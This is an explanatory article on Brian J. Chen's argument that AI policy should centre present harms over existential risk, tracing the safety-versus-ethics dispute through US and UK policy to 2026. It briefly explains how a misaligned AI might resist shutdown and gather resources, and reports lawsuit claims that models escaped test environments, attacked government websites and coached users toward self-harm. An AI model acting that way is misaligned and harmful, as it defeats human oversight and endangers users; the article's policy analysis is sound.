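# Brian J. Chen's case against AI policy centered on existential risk

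## Who Brian J. Chen is and what the dispute is about

Brian J. Chen is a lawyer and the policy director of Data & Society, a U.S. nonprofit institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology. Since 2023, Chen has argued that governments should base AI policy on the harms AI already causes and on who holds power over the technology, rather than on the possibility that AI destroys humanity. This argument is part of a wider dispute among people who all favor regulating AI but disagree about which dangers should come first. The answer affects what companies must disclose, which agencies get staff and money, and whose complaints count as evidence.

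### Chen and Data & Society

Chen came to AI policy from policing and labor law. At New York University School of Law's Policing Project, Chen served on the team monitoring a federal consent decree, a court-enforced agreement that required the Cleveland police to reform their practices. Data & Society (2023) announced Chen as its new policy director and credited Chen with leading the effort to give Cleveland residents a say in new rules on the use of force, community policing, and search and seizure. Chen's work at the Policing Project also included community oversight of the technology that police departments adopt, according to Data & Society's staff biography, *Brian Chen*.

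Chen then became a senior staff attorney at the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights organization, and advocated for people who work through apps. Chen argued that Uber drivers and DoorDash couriers go without a minimum wage, overtime pay and federal protection from discrimination because companies wrongly call them independent contractors. In the organization's *78 Groups Urge Congress to Extend Labor Protections*, Chen opposed a separate federal category for these workers and asked Congress to extend ordinary employment law to them instead. Both jobs concerned an imbalance of power and how far new rules could correct it, and Chen brought that question to technology policy in February 2023.

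The researcher danah boyd founded Data & Society (Palfrey, 2026, *danah boyd, Data Are Made, Not Found*). The institute says it studies the social, political and economic implications of "data-centric technologies, automation, and AI" (Data & Society, *About Us*). Its researchers look for evidence against the idea that technology is the best or only answer to social problems. The policy director takes their findings to legislators, agencies, companies and advocacy groups, and Chen still held that post in 2026, according to Data & Society. The institute's interests now extend well beyond biased software. In October 2026, Data & Society and the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, appointed three residents to study how public policy should shape investment in generative AI (Roosevelt Institute, 2026).

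### The terms, and the case for putting existential risk first

Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI safety is work to prevent harm from AI, though many people use the term only for work on severe risks from advanced systems. Chen also uses it for the community that does this work. AI ethics covers research and advocacy on discrimination, surveillance, labor, accountability and other social effects. Present harms are those AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions on housing, jobs, benefits or policing.

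None of these labels is neutral. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that a discriminatory police tool is not a safety issue for the people it affects. Calling only one side "ethics" is misleading, because concern for future generations is also an ethical position. They also question dividing the issues into near-term and long-term ones, because discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future and loss of control over AI could do serious harm within a decade.

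People who prioritize existential risk point out that AI capabilities are growing fast and unpredictably, and they see no reason why the growth should stop at the human level. If it continues, they argue, developers will eventually be able to build autonomous systems that outdo people at the skills that keep people in charge, such as planning, research and persuasion.

Such a system would act on goals, and nobody yet has a method for ensuring that those goals match human ones. Researchers call this the control problem. Part of the problem, as Bristow and colleagues explain, is specifying what people want in enough detail to cover every situation and rule out every misreading. A capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to gather resources and stop its operators from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. The argument does not require the system to be malicious,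 conscious or self-aware, although Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, describes the existential-risk camp as warning about "self-aware machines."

Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause, and the next model is better. But if an AI system permanently escaped human control, engineers would have no chance to correct the mistake. People who hold this view conclude that preparation has to come before the danger is visible, even though there have been no victims so far, because the necessary research may take longer than building the systems.

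The size of the possible loss carries much of the weight. Suppose, purely for illustration, that preparation could lower the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 800,000 lives in expectation:

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000

Longtermists, who give people in the far future the same moral weight as people today, would also count the lives of everyone not yet born, but the argument doesn't depend on including them.

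The multiplication is only as reliable as the probability that goes into it, and critics object most strongly to that probability. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics say that safety researchers put numbers on catastrophe without evidence and fail to describe how AI would cause it. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss uncontrollable AI without sound arguments of their own. They can also point to alarm among the people building the technology. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), an essay by an opponent of slowing AI down, quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, as warning that developers believe AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the risk above 10 percent. These are personal judgments rather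 than measurements, but they make it hard to maintain that nobody close to the work believes in the danger.

### How two communities came to look like rivals

The tension is several years old, but it became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs in an open letter to pause training for at least six months on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. More than 30,000 people signed. Researchers who study the social effects of AI objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention and disregarded harm the industry was already causing.

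By then, both sides had grievances. People in AI ethics saw money, recruits and access to government going to the safety community, and some had suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms at companies that later embraced talk of existential risk. Safety researchers complained that critics insulted them instead of making arguments, calling their concerns a fetish or a pseudo-religion. Bristow and colleagues considered the subject so sensitive that they withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who had commented on their draft.

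Bristow and colleagues reject the caricature in which AI ethics is only about social harm and treats every advance as hype, while AI safety is only about extinction and treats it as a technical puzzle. They still identify several differences between the two fields, and do not conclude that the quarrel is a misunderstanding.

| Point of difference | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that people lose control of AI | Real, if development continues | Negligible, if not zero, in the foreseeable future |
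| Values | Mainly utilitarian: the interests of the greatest number, including future generations | Priority for people who carry the heaviest burdens now |
| Intellectual roots | Control theory, and a community formed around existential risk | Work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies |
| Developers' room to act | Limited by competition and geopolitics | Considerable, and responsibility comes with it |

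The disagreement about losing control has the most influence, because it drives views on urgency, spending and which regulations are proportionate. It also affects trust, since someone who finds the scenario absurd will tend to suspect the motives of anyone who raises it. But a view about what AI will be able to do does not settle whose suffering matters most, so a person can expect dangerous systems and still want policy to begin with the worst off. Many people hold such mixed positions, and the paper lists other groups who fit neither side, among them open-source developers, security professionals and libertarians.

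The two communities also agree on more than the dispute suggests. Both distrust companies to police themselves, want enforceable rules, support many of the same proposals, and worry that design flaws will be harder to reverse later. Bristow and colleagues also make a point relevant to Chen's case, that talk of extinction can serve technology companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting investors, and steering regulators away from copyright and surveillance. That could be true whether or not the risk is real. Their paper interprets the debate and does not survey opinion, so it shows that these positions exist but not how many people hold each one.

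### From the Blueprint to the AI Safety Summit

On October 4, 2022, a year before governments adopted the language of "AI safety," the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) released the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Blueprint started instead from documented problems: unsafe or biased systems in patient care, and hiring and credit algorithms that reproduce existing inequities. It has five principles.

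- Safe and effective systems: people should have protection from systems that are dangerous or do not work.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: automated systems should not put people at an unjustified disadvantage because of race, sex, age, disability or another characteristic that the law protects.
- Data privacy: people should have protection from abusive uses of their data.
- Notice and explanation: people should know when an automated system is in use and how it affects them.
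- Human alternatives: people should be able to turn to a person instead of the machine when they need one.

The National Law Review's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Blueprint* calls the Blueprint a "non-binding set of guidelines" and describes its safety principle as consulting affected communities, testing systems before deployment, and monitoring them afterwards. Safety was therefore part of the rival approach from the beginning. The Blueprint differed by starting with the people affected by decisions about jobs, homes or medical treatment, regardless of how sophisticated the software was.

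On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, a Congressional Research Service summary by Harris and Jaikaran (2024). The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covers both sets of concerns. It imposes reporting duties on the makers of "dual-use foundation models," large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts produce biological weapons or evading human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for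 a model trained mainly on biological sequences.

The order also addressed civil rights. Biden instructed the Attorney General to report on AI in sentencing, bail, police surveillance and crime forecasting. The housing department had to issue guidance on tenant screening, and the health department had to plan for automated benefits systems, including appeals to human reviewers. Companies building the largest models had to report to the government, while the civil rights provisions relied mostly on guidance, plans and studies from agencies. *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records that the order was revoked on January 20, 2025.

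Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US Embassy in London on November 1, 2023, the day before joining the British government's AI Safety Summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and bioweapons could endanger humanity, then applied the word "existential" to present harms. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health plan, Harris asked, "is that not existential for him?" Harris also gave the examples of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. Harris's definition of AI safety required addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk," from threats to humanity to those facing individuals and communities.

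Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), the institute would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It would both evaluate dangerous capabilities and write technical guidance on algorithmic discrimination, privacy and the labeling of AI-generated content. The fact sheet described a British counterpart as "planned". According to Chen, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that institute within days of Biden's order.

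At the summit on November 1 and 2, the European Union and 28 countries agreed on a common statement, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They called fairness, privacy, bias and accountability "critically important." They also warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm," a broader category than extinction, through misuse or problems of control. For harms in housing, employment or justice, the governments welcomed the work under way in existing forums, but for the most advanced models they set out a new agenda of shared research, testing and risk-based policy.

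### Two arguments under one heading

Two weeks later Chen published the essay on "AI safety," conceding that AI should be safe but urging people who care about its real-world harms to resist the banner. Chen argues that "AI safety," as a political banner, narrows what reformers can ask for. Chen also argues that attention to speculative risk must not come at the expense of known harms. The institute raised the same concern in a March 2024 letter with the Center for Democracy & Technology. Data & Society's *Policy Engagement* (2024) lists that letter under the two organizations' names, not Chen's. The first argument is about language and the second is about priorities, though people often combine them. The banner could narrow reform without diverting money from present harms, and fear of extinction could crowd out other causes under any name.

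## Why Chen objects to "AI safety" as a banner for policy

Chen objects to the phrase "AI safety" on political grounds, expecting reformers who organize around it to win procedures for running AI systems more carefully but lose the chance to change who controls and profits from those systems.

### How the argument runs

Chen starts from the idea that AI safety is a community as well as a goal. Its members, Chen says, have money and connections, worry mainly about existential risk, and increasingly set the terms of public debate. Chen contrasts them with advocates who work on AI's effects on workers, the climate, and civil and human rights.

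Politicians want the support of both groups, and almost nobody can object to "safe AI." Chen's example is Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered both sets of concerns. Many advocacy groups applauded the order, and Chen calls the maneuver smart politics.

But Chen expects the combined agenda to shrink to what an agency can administer: "standards here, reporting requirements there." Chen does not explain why, but presumably such a broad coalition can agree on testing and paperwork more easily than on who should own data or how much power workers should have. The agenda would then not address the constant surveillance and the decline of worker power that, in Chen's view, make AI profitable.

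Suppose a warehouse uses software to time its workers (the example is not Chen's). A safety rule might require the employer to test the software for errors, check whether it marks down older workers unfairly, and report the results. The employer could do all of that and still record the workers' every movement and use the recordings to set the pace of work. The software would be more accurate, but the workers would have no more say over it.

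This is why Chen advises reformers to resist the banner, while conceding that AI should be safe. The essay credits people in civil society, universities, government and companies' ethics teams with making AI safer by strengthening privacy and reducing bias. Chen therefore does not object to audits themselves, but worries that they will become the only thing reformers can demand. Chen also hedges throughout, writing that the banner "may" narrow the debate, so a single counterexample would not refute the argument.

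### The community behind the phrase

For the claim about a community, Chen cites *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. To learn how the AI safety community forms and sustains itself, they examined four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community," meaning people who share values and ways of producing knowledge. The groups were united by an interest in existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

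According to Ahmed and colleagues, recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes a job at an AI company and then reads safety papers that circulate on the same forums. Community members spread through companies, universities and policy organizations, so their ideas keep reaching public debate. It also helped that the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried funded many such projects in 2022 through the FTX Future Fund. The community survived the fund's collapse.

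In an interview for *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said that some of the fund's recipients were computer science professors who used the money to take a semester off teaching and saw it as an ordinary grant, without asking about the ideas behind it. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that carried the paper, both had ties to Data & Society, so this research comes from Chen's own side of the dispute.

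The study describes how the AI safety community works and deliberately examines the AI ethics community in less depth, so it can't show that safety researchers are more insular or more ideological than their critics. There is also more disagreement inside the field than the word "community" suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as that the main threat is a takeover by AI with the wrong goals.

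People close to the field, though, largely agree with Ahmed about its insularity. Some of the experts in those interviews named it as one of the community's big mistakes, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article that urges the movement to seek wider public support. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also support Chen's distinction between the goal and the group in *What Is AI Safety?*. They argue that the simplest definition of the field, which would include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits poorly with how safety researchers and organizations talk.

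Chen's phrase "self-aware machines" is harder to defend, because the community's usual argument does not depend on self-awareness. The phrase makes the community's fear sound like science fiction, and so easier to dismiss than it should be. Émile P. Torres, who spent ten years in the movement and now criticizes it, told Hendrix that its members fear a superintelligent system would destroy humanity inadvertently, because its values were misaligned. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces this emphasis on capability rather than self-awareness to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines could come to dominate people as they grew more efficient.

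Chen also repeats the charge that people who warn of doom are distracting the public from their own business interests. Motives and funding can explain why an idea spreads, and they are a good reason to want evidence from people with no stake in it, but they do not show whether the idea is true.

Neither objection defeats Chen's argument about the banner, because "AI safety" could be a bad slogan even if the danger is real. But both give advocates reason to hesitate before taking Chen's advice. If people could lose control of advanced AI, tests and audits protect everyone, including those whom AI already harms. Advocates who stay out of the safety coalition would have less influence over how governments write the rules for testing and auditing.

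### The Truman-era "right to safety"

Chen's evidence that a demand for safety can go wrong comes from *The First Civil Right*, a history of American prisons by the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. According to Princeton University's summary of the book (2014), Murakawa traces the country's huge prison population to the civil-rights liberalism of the 1940s, further back than the usual explanation, which is a conservative backlash against civil rights together with the war on drugs.

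After the Second World War, white mobs were still lynching Black Americans, often while local police protected the attackers. *How White Liberals Used Civil Rights to Create More Prisons*, The Nation's review of the book, explains that Washington acted because the killings had become an international scandal and northern liberals had begun to rely on Black voters. President Harry Truman's administration promised Americans a "right to safety and security," which it defined as freedom from "lawless violence."

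Murakawa argues that liberals set out to correct "the lawlessness, not the lethality, of racial violence." If the wrong lay in breaking the law, then violence that followed the law was no longer part of their complaint. Truman's civil rights committee wrote that society could not let people be "imprisoned or killed in the absence of due process of law." This implied that the state could imprison and kill people as long as officials followed the rules.

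Since local police were part of the problem, the federal government offered oversight, training and money to make them more professional. Its goal shifted from stopping the violence to modernizing the police. In the 1960s President Lyndon Johnson went further, describing police and prisons, like teachers and schools, as services that needed federal funds.

Liberals also thought of racism mainly as individual prejudice, so they tried to replace the discretion of judges and officials with neutral rules. Murakawa finds the same reasoning in the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which limited judges' freedom in sentencing and abolished federal parole. The number of federal prisoners then rose steeply. By that time, in Chen's retelling, many reformers could ask only whether the state had searched, arrested or executed each person correctly, and had little room left to challenge punishment itself.

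Chen fears the same will happen with AI. "Unsafe" systems would be treated as lawless violence was, and systems that passed an audit would gain the legitimacy that lawful violence had. Activists would be left "enforcing a routine of technical auditing, evaluation, and risk mitigation."

### How well the comparison fits

The comparison works only if safety rules make the practices they still allow harder to criticize, which is plausible. For example, a landlord whose tenant-screening software has passed a bias test can point to the result when tenants object that the software collects too much information about them.

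Chen's argument also requires that something objectionable remain after everyone has followed the rules. In Murakawa's case that is obvious, since a lawful killing is still a killing. Chen assumes, without arguing for it, that collecting people's data and weakening workers are wrongs of this kind. A reader who thinks a well-tested hiring tool is simply a good tool will not see what reformers have lost.

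The two cases differ most in whether the reform strengthens the institution it targets. Federal money and training made the police, the institution doing the harm, larger and stronger. An audit requirement costs an AI company money and gives it no new power over anyone, although a good result may help it sell its product.

Safety rules can also stop a technology altogether, not just administer it. Burrell, a critic from Chen's own circle, used the language of safety to keep refusal possible, telling Hendrix that some uses of AI may be unacceptably unsafe or risky and citing the licensing and safety regulation of cars as a precedent.

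Chen's argument also relies on too simple a history. The Nation praises Murakawa's book but objects that it relies almost entirely on congressional records. The book leaves out the private prison lobby, which wrote bills and gave money to members of Congress, and Democrats' fear of looking soft on crime. Prison populations also grew in many other countries during the same decades. To the extent that these other causes explain the growth in imprisonment, Truman's choice of words explains less of it.

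The demand for safety did not come only from politicians. The MAAH Stone Book Award's *The Politics of Safety* describes Shannon King's history of Black New Yorkers who campaigned against both crime and police brutality in the 1930s and 1940s. They asked for police protection and a fair share of city resources, and mostly got more punishment. This supports Chen's suspicion of how governments respond to calls for safety. But these New Yorkers had good reason to demand safety, and dropping the word would not have protected them from crime or police brutality.

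Murakawa's history is therefore more useful as a warning about one way reform can go wrong than as a prediction about AI policy. Whether AI policy has gone wrong in the same way depends on what governments and campaigners have done since 2023.

### The prediction in 2025 and 2026

At first, the safety bureaucracy was too short-lived to entrench anything. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. The entry for the administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists removing regulations first among the plan's methods, although the plan also supported model evaluations and biosecurity. By contrast, federal support for the police grew under one president after another.

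Trump revived government review in June 2026, when he signed an order on access to powerful models before their release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. After the industry objected, the signed version allowed 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

The closest match to Chen's prediction is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump published on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists four commitments:

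- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check their alignment, and block cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an outside auditor to verify that the controls work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and read the auditor's reports

The companies had already adopted several of these practices. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up part of the bargain as "police yourselves."

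On December 3, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

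None of the four commitments deals with discrimination, workers or data collection. Biden's order had at least covered civil rights as well as technical safety, but the Accord kept only technical safety. Companies are looking for new kinds of data to train robots, and workplaces are a major source. At a factory in Tamil Nadu, India, workers wear cameras on their heads that record how they move. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) write in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* that concerns about worker data have "mostly flown under the radar."

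Chen expected all this, but the phrase "AI safety" may not have caused it. If an administration that dislikes regulation negotiates with companies that prefer to supervise themselves, the result would probably be similar whatever the policy was called.

Six weeks after the Accord, campaigners used safety arguments to ask for far more. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want a court order to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and enjoyment.

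As evidence, the nonprofits cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could destroy civilization, along with incidents in which models escaped test environments and attacked government websites. In their complaint, the nonprofits object that no other industry may treat unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all," as inevitable. Public Citizen was surely aware of present harms, since it had signed the March 2024 letter that asked officials not to neglect them. It has also used the industry's warnings to argue against the industry. In a separate statement, Public Citizen's JB Branch said that "Big Tech does not get to unleash powerful AI systems," fight regulation and then ask for help.

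A halt would not change who owns the companies or what data they collect, so it would not achieve everything Chen means by structural change. But it would take the decision to build more powerful systems away from the companies, which no audit does. The court has not ruled, and the plaintiffs may lose, but the suit still counts against Chen's claim about what reformers can ask for in the name of safety. Judging by the Accord, Chen's prediction about what they actually receive has held up better.

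State governments have made similar demands, and some cite both present and future dangers in the same lawsuit. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. According to Claims Journal, they also want to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. In September, Florida had asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause is a larger concession than anything in the Accord, though it was voluntary.

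The two camps may also be moving closer in Congress. Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes a possible alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans who want both to curb the big technology companies and to slow AI down. Some safety advocates would welcome it. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that concerns about jobs, surveillance, data centers and extinction risk all stem from billionaire investors and executives who answer to nobody. The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a movement about everything would end up dropping existential risk, the danger that brought the safety community together. A poll cited in the same article puts that risk last among the public's concerns about AI. Chen fears instead that a broad coalition will abandon structural change.

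## Does attention to existential risk come at the expense of present harms?

Chen's second argument, about priorities, would hold even if no one used the phrase "AI safety." It appears most fully in a letter that 21 organizations sent to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on March 18, 2024. Her department oversees NIST, which was then setting up the US AI Safety Institute. Chen did not sign as an individual, but the letter lists Chen and Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, as contacts.

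### The letter to Raimondo

The letter's signatories included the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists. Data & Society described it as a response to the focus on speculative risks "by some in industry and government." The Center for Democracy & Technology published the letter as *Ensuring "AI safety" into the future* (2024). In it, the signatories accept that novel risks deserve some attention, but not at the expense of work on existing harms.

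Chen calls the evidence for existential risk "in many ways speculative" and cites a complaint from the House science committee that research on the subject is often self-referential. He contrasts this with a long list of documented harms. Medicare insurers had used algorithms to cut off care for older patients, language models had repeated false beliefs about race and medicine, and police had arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant after a false facial recognition match.

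NIST was facing budget cuts, and the signatories expected it to make hard choices. They urged it to keep working on present harms because the methods would also be useful later. They argue that testing before deployment, impact assessment, continuing measurement and remedies for people harmed are "evergreen" and would help officials discover new threats, such as an AI system hijacking critical infrastructure.

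The argument depends mostly on the claim about methods. If that claim is right, NIST loses little by starting with the harms it can already see. But if the methods are shared, a test designed for a future danger might also improve the tests for present ones. The better reason to start with present harms is that people can check the results. An auditor can check a judgment that a hiring tool is fair by looking at who got the jobs, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk that way.

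Some of the wording came from Data & Society's executive director, Janet Haven, who had addressed a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" three months earlier. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, called hypothetical AI threats "unprovable and unfalsifiable." That is too strong, because although nobody can observe extinction in time to learn from it, the argument for existential risk also includes predictions about how AI systems will behave before then, which events can confirm or refute.

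### Does the letter contradict the essay?

Four months before the letter, Chen told advocates to resist "AI safety" as a label. The letter asks NIST to adopt "a broad view of 'AI safety'" that covers all algorithmic harms, which looks like the merger Chen warned against.

The essay and the letter can be partly reconciled. The essay advises a movement on its slogans, while the letter addresses an agency that already had a Safety Institute and a list of tasks from the president. Several signatories belonged to the institute's consortium. Refusing to use the word "safety" would not have changed the institute's name, but defining the word broadly might have changed what its staff worked on. The letter is also a compromise among 21 organizations, not one person's views.

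The letter's requests are harder to reconcile with the essay. The signatories ask for measurement, auditing, evaluation and risk mitigation, almost the same list that Chen feared would become the limit of reform. They do not ask who should own data or how much power workers should have. Haven's earlier testimony defended "refusal," the option not to use an AI system at all, but the letter leaves this out. The omission makes sense because NIST writes standards and cannot ban products, but it also illustrates how people limit their requests to what the agency receiving them can do.

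### Public attention

People who call existential risk a distraction may mean that it uses up public attention, takes money and staff, or steers governments toward the wrong rules. Evidence about one of these claims does not settle the others.

Public attention is the easiest part of this question to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years,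 and how large the impact would be.

The table gives the average change in ratings among people who read the catastrophic headlines. A dash means the study did not report that measure on that scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Immediate harm is likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
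| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The headlines made people take catastrophe more seriously without consistently making them care less about immediate harm. The exception, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

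These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a frightening story pushes other worries out of a reader's mind, but weaker evidence about public debate. Participants rated each worry separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments also measured the effect of a few headlines, not years of coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI systems as human, likewise says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and expertise.

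### Money and staff

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why competition for money could go either way. Olle Häggström is a Swedish mathematician who sympathizes with both fields but places his own work mainly in AI safety. The reasoning comes down to simple arithmetic. If T is everything that society spends on the effects of AI, S the part for AI safety and E the part for AI ethics, then:

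change in E = change in T − change in S

If total funding for AI safety and AI ethics is fixed, an extra $10 million for safety means $10 million less for ethics. But alarm about AI might also increase the total. If the total grew by $15 million and safety received $10 million of that, ethics would gain $5 million.

Häggström cites an analysis by Erich Grunewald of indicators such as online searches, social media followers and foundation grants in 2023, after the release of GPT-4 and two open letters about catastrophic risk. Most of the indicators suggested that AI ethics had gained attention and resources. In November 2023, ten foundations also announced more than $200 million for work on AI in the public interest. Häggström cautions that other causes could explain the increase, most obviously ChatGPT, which drew attention to everything about AI. The increase also doesn't show that ethics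 groups got as much as they would have without the talk of extinction.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp argue that existential risk does compete with present harms for attention. They cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. They also note that a fellowship the foundation funded placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's AI forums. The sum shows that safety research had a wealthy funder, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to civil rights groups. The fellowship is stronger evidence of competition, since access to lawmakers is harder to expand than a budget. Even so, Haven testified at one of those forums.

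Müller and Spielkamp's deeper objection is to the longtermist calculations of some funders, in which countless future lives outweigh any present injustice. They conclude that work on existential risk and work on present harms cannot coexist fairly while one side uses this method. The objection does not apply to people who worry about existential risk from AI because it threatens those alive today. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument, but he advises colleagues to emphasize the danger to people alive today when they speak publicly.

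The letter to Raimondo makes a narrower and more plausible claim than either side of this dispute. Donors can increase their giving, but an agency facing cuts has to divide a limited number of specialists between competing priorities. The signatories noted that NIST had hurried to hire experts on novel risks, but they gave no figures for how it divided its staff. The letter therefore identifies where a trade-off was likely but doesn't show that one had happened.

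### Official priorities after January 2025

In June 2025, five months after President Trump revoked Biden's order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed its evaluations toward demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework, which the letter's signatories had relied on as a lasting foundation.

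In February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That July the institute launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Müller and Spielkamp cite the project as a sign of where resources go.

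In both countries, then, work on dangerous capabilities survived and work on bias lost its place. The signatories had feared this outcome, but the causes differed. The Trump administration opposed the work on bias in its own right and cut equity programs across the government. It also had little sympathy for talk of existential risk. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI. Bias research at NIST would probably have suffered even without any talk of extinction.

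Britain fits the distraction argument better. Its government kept the institute, its experts and its concern about losing control of AI, but explicitly excluded bias from the institute's work. Yet the institute also took on fraud and sexual abuse, which are present harms. The government favored threats it could describe as security problems over injustices in how employers, landlords and public agencies use AI.

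Häggström describes a third camp alongside ethics and safety, the accelerationists, who fear that regulation will slow progress. He regards the first two camps as natural allies against the third. His account helps explain what happened in the United States in 2025, when accelerationists had the most influence in Washington and did more damage to the ethics agenda than safety researchers had. An alliance between ethics and safety would not have protected everything, however, because a government can accept the safety camp's warnings about weapons while ignoring the ethics camp's concerns about discrimination.

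### Replies from people who fear existential risk

No safety-focused writer appears to have answered Chen directly, but there are replies to the general argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms. Häggström's main reply is that this depends on whether the danger is real. If existential risk is a "ghost story," as Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the AI industry, has called it, then any money spent on it is wasted, but if it is real, asking people to stop discussing it is reckless. Häggström also found that ethicists often urge safety researchers to step back, while the reverse is rare.

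Häggström then speculates that ethicists dismiss the danger because of political ideology and a habit of mocking science fiction. This and Chen's remark about the business interests of people who warn of doom both concern motives, not whether the danger is real.

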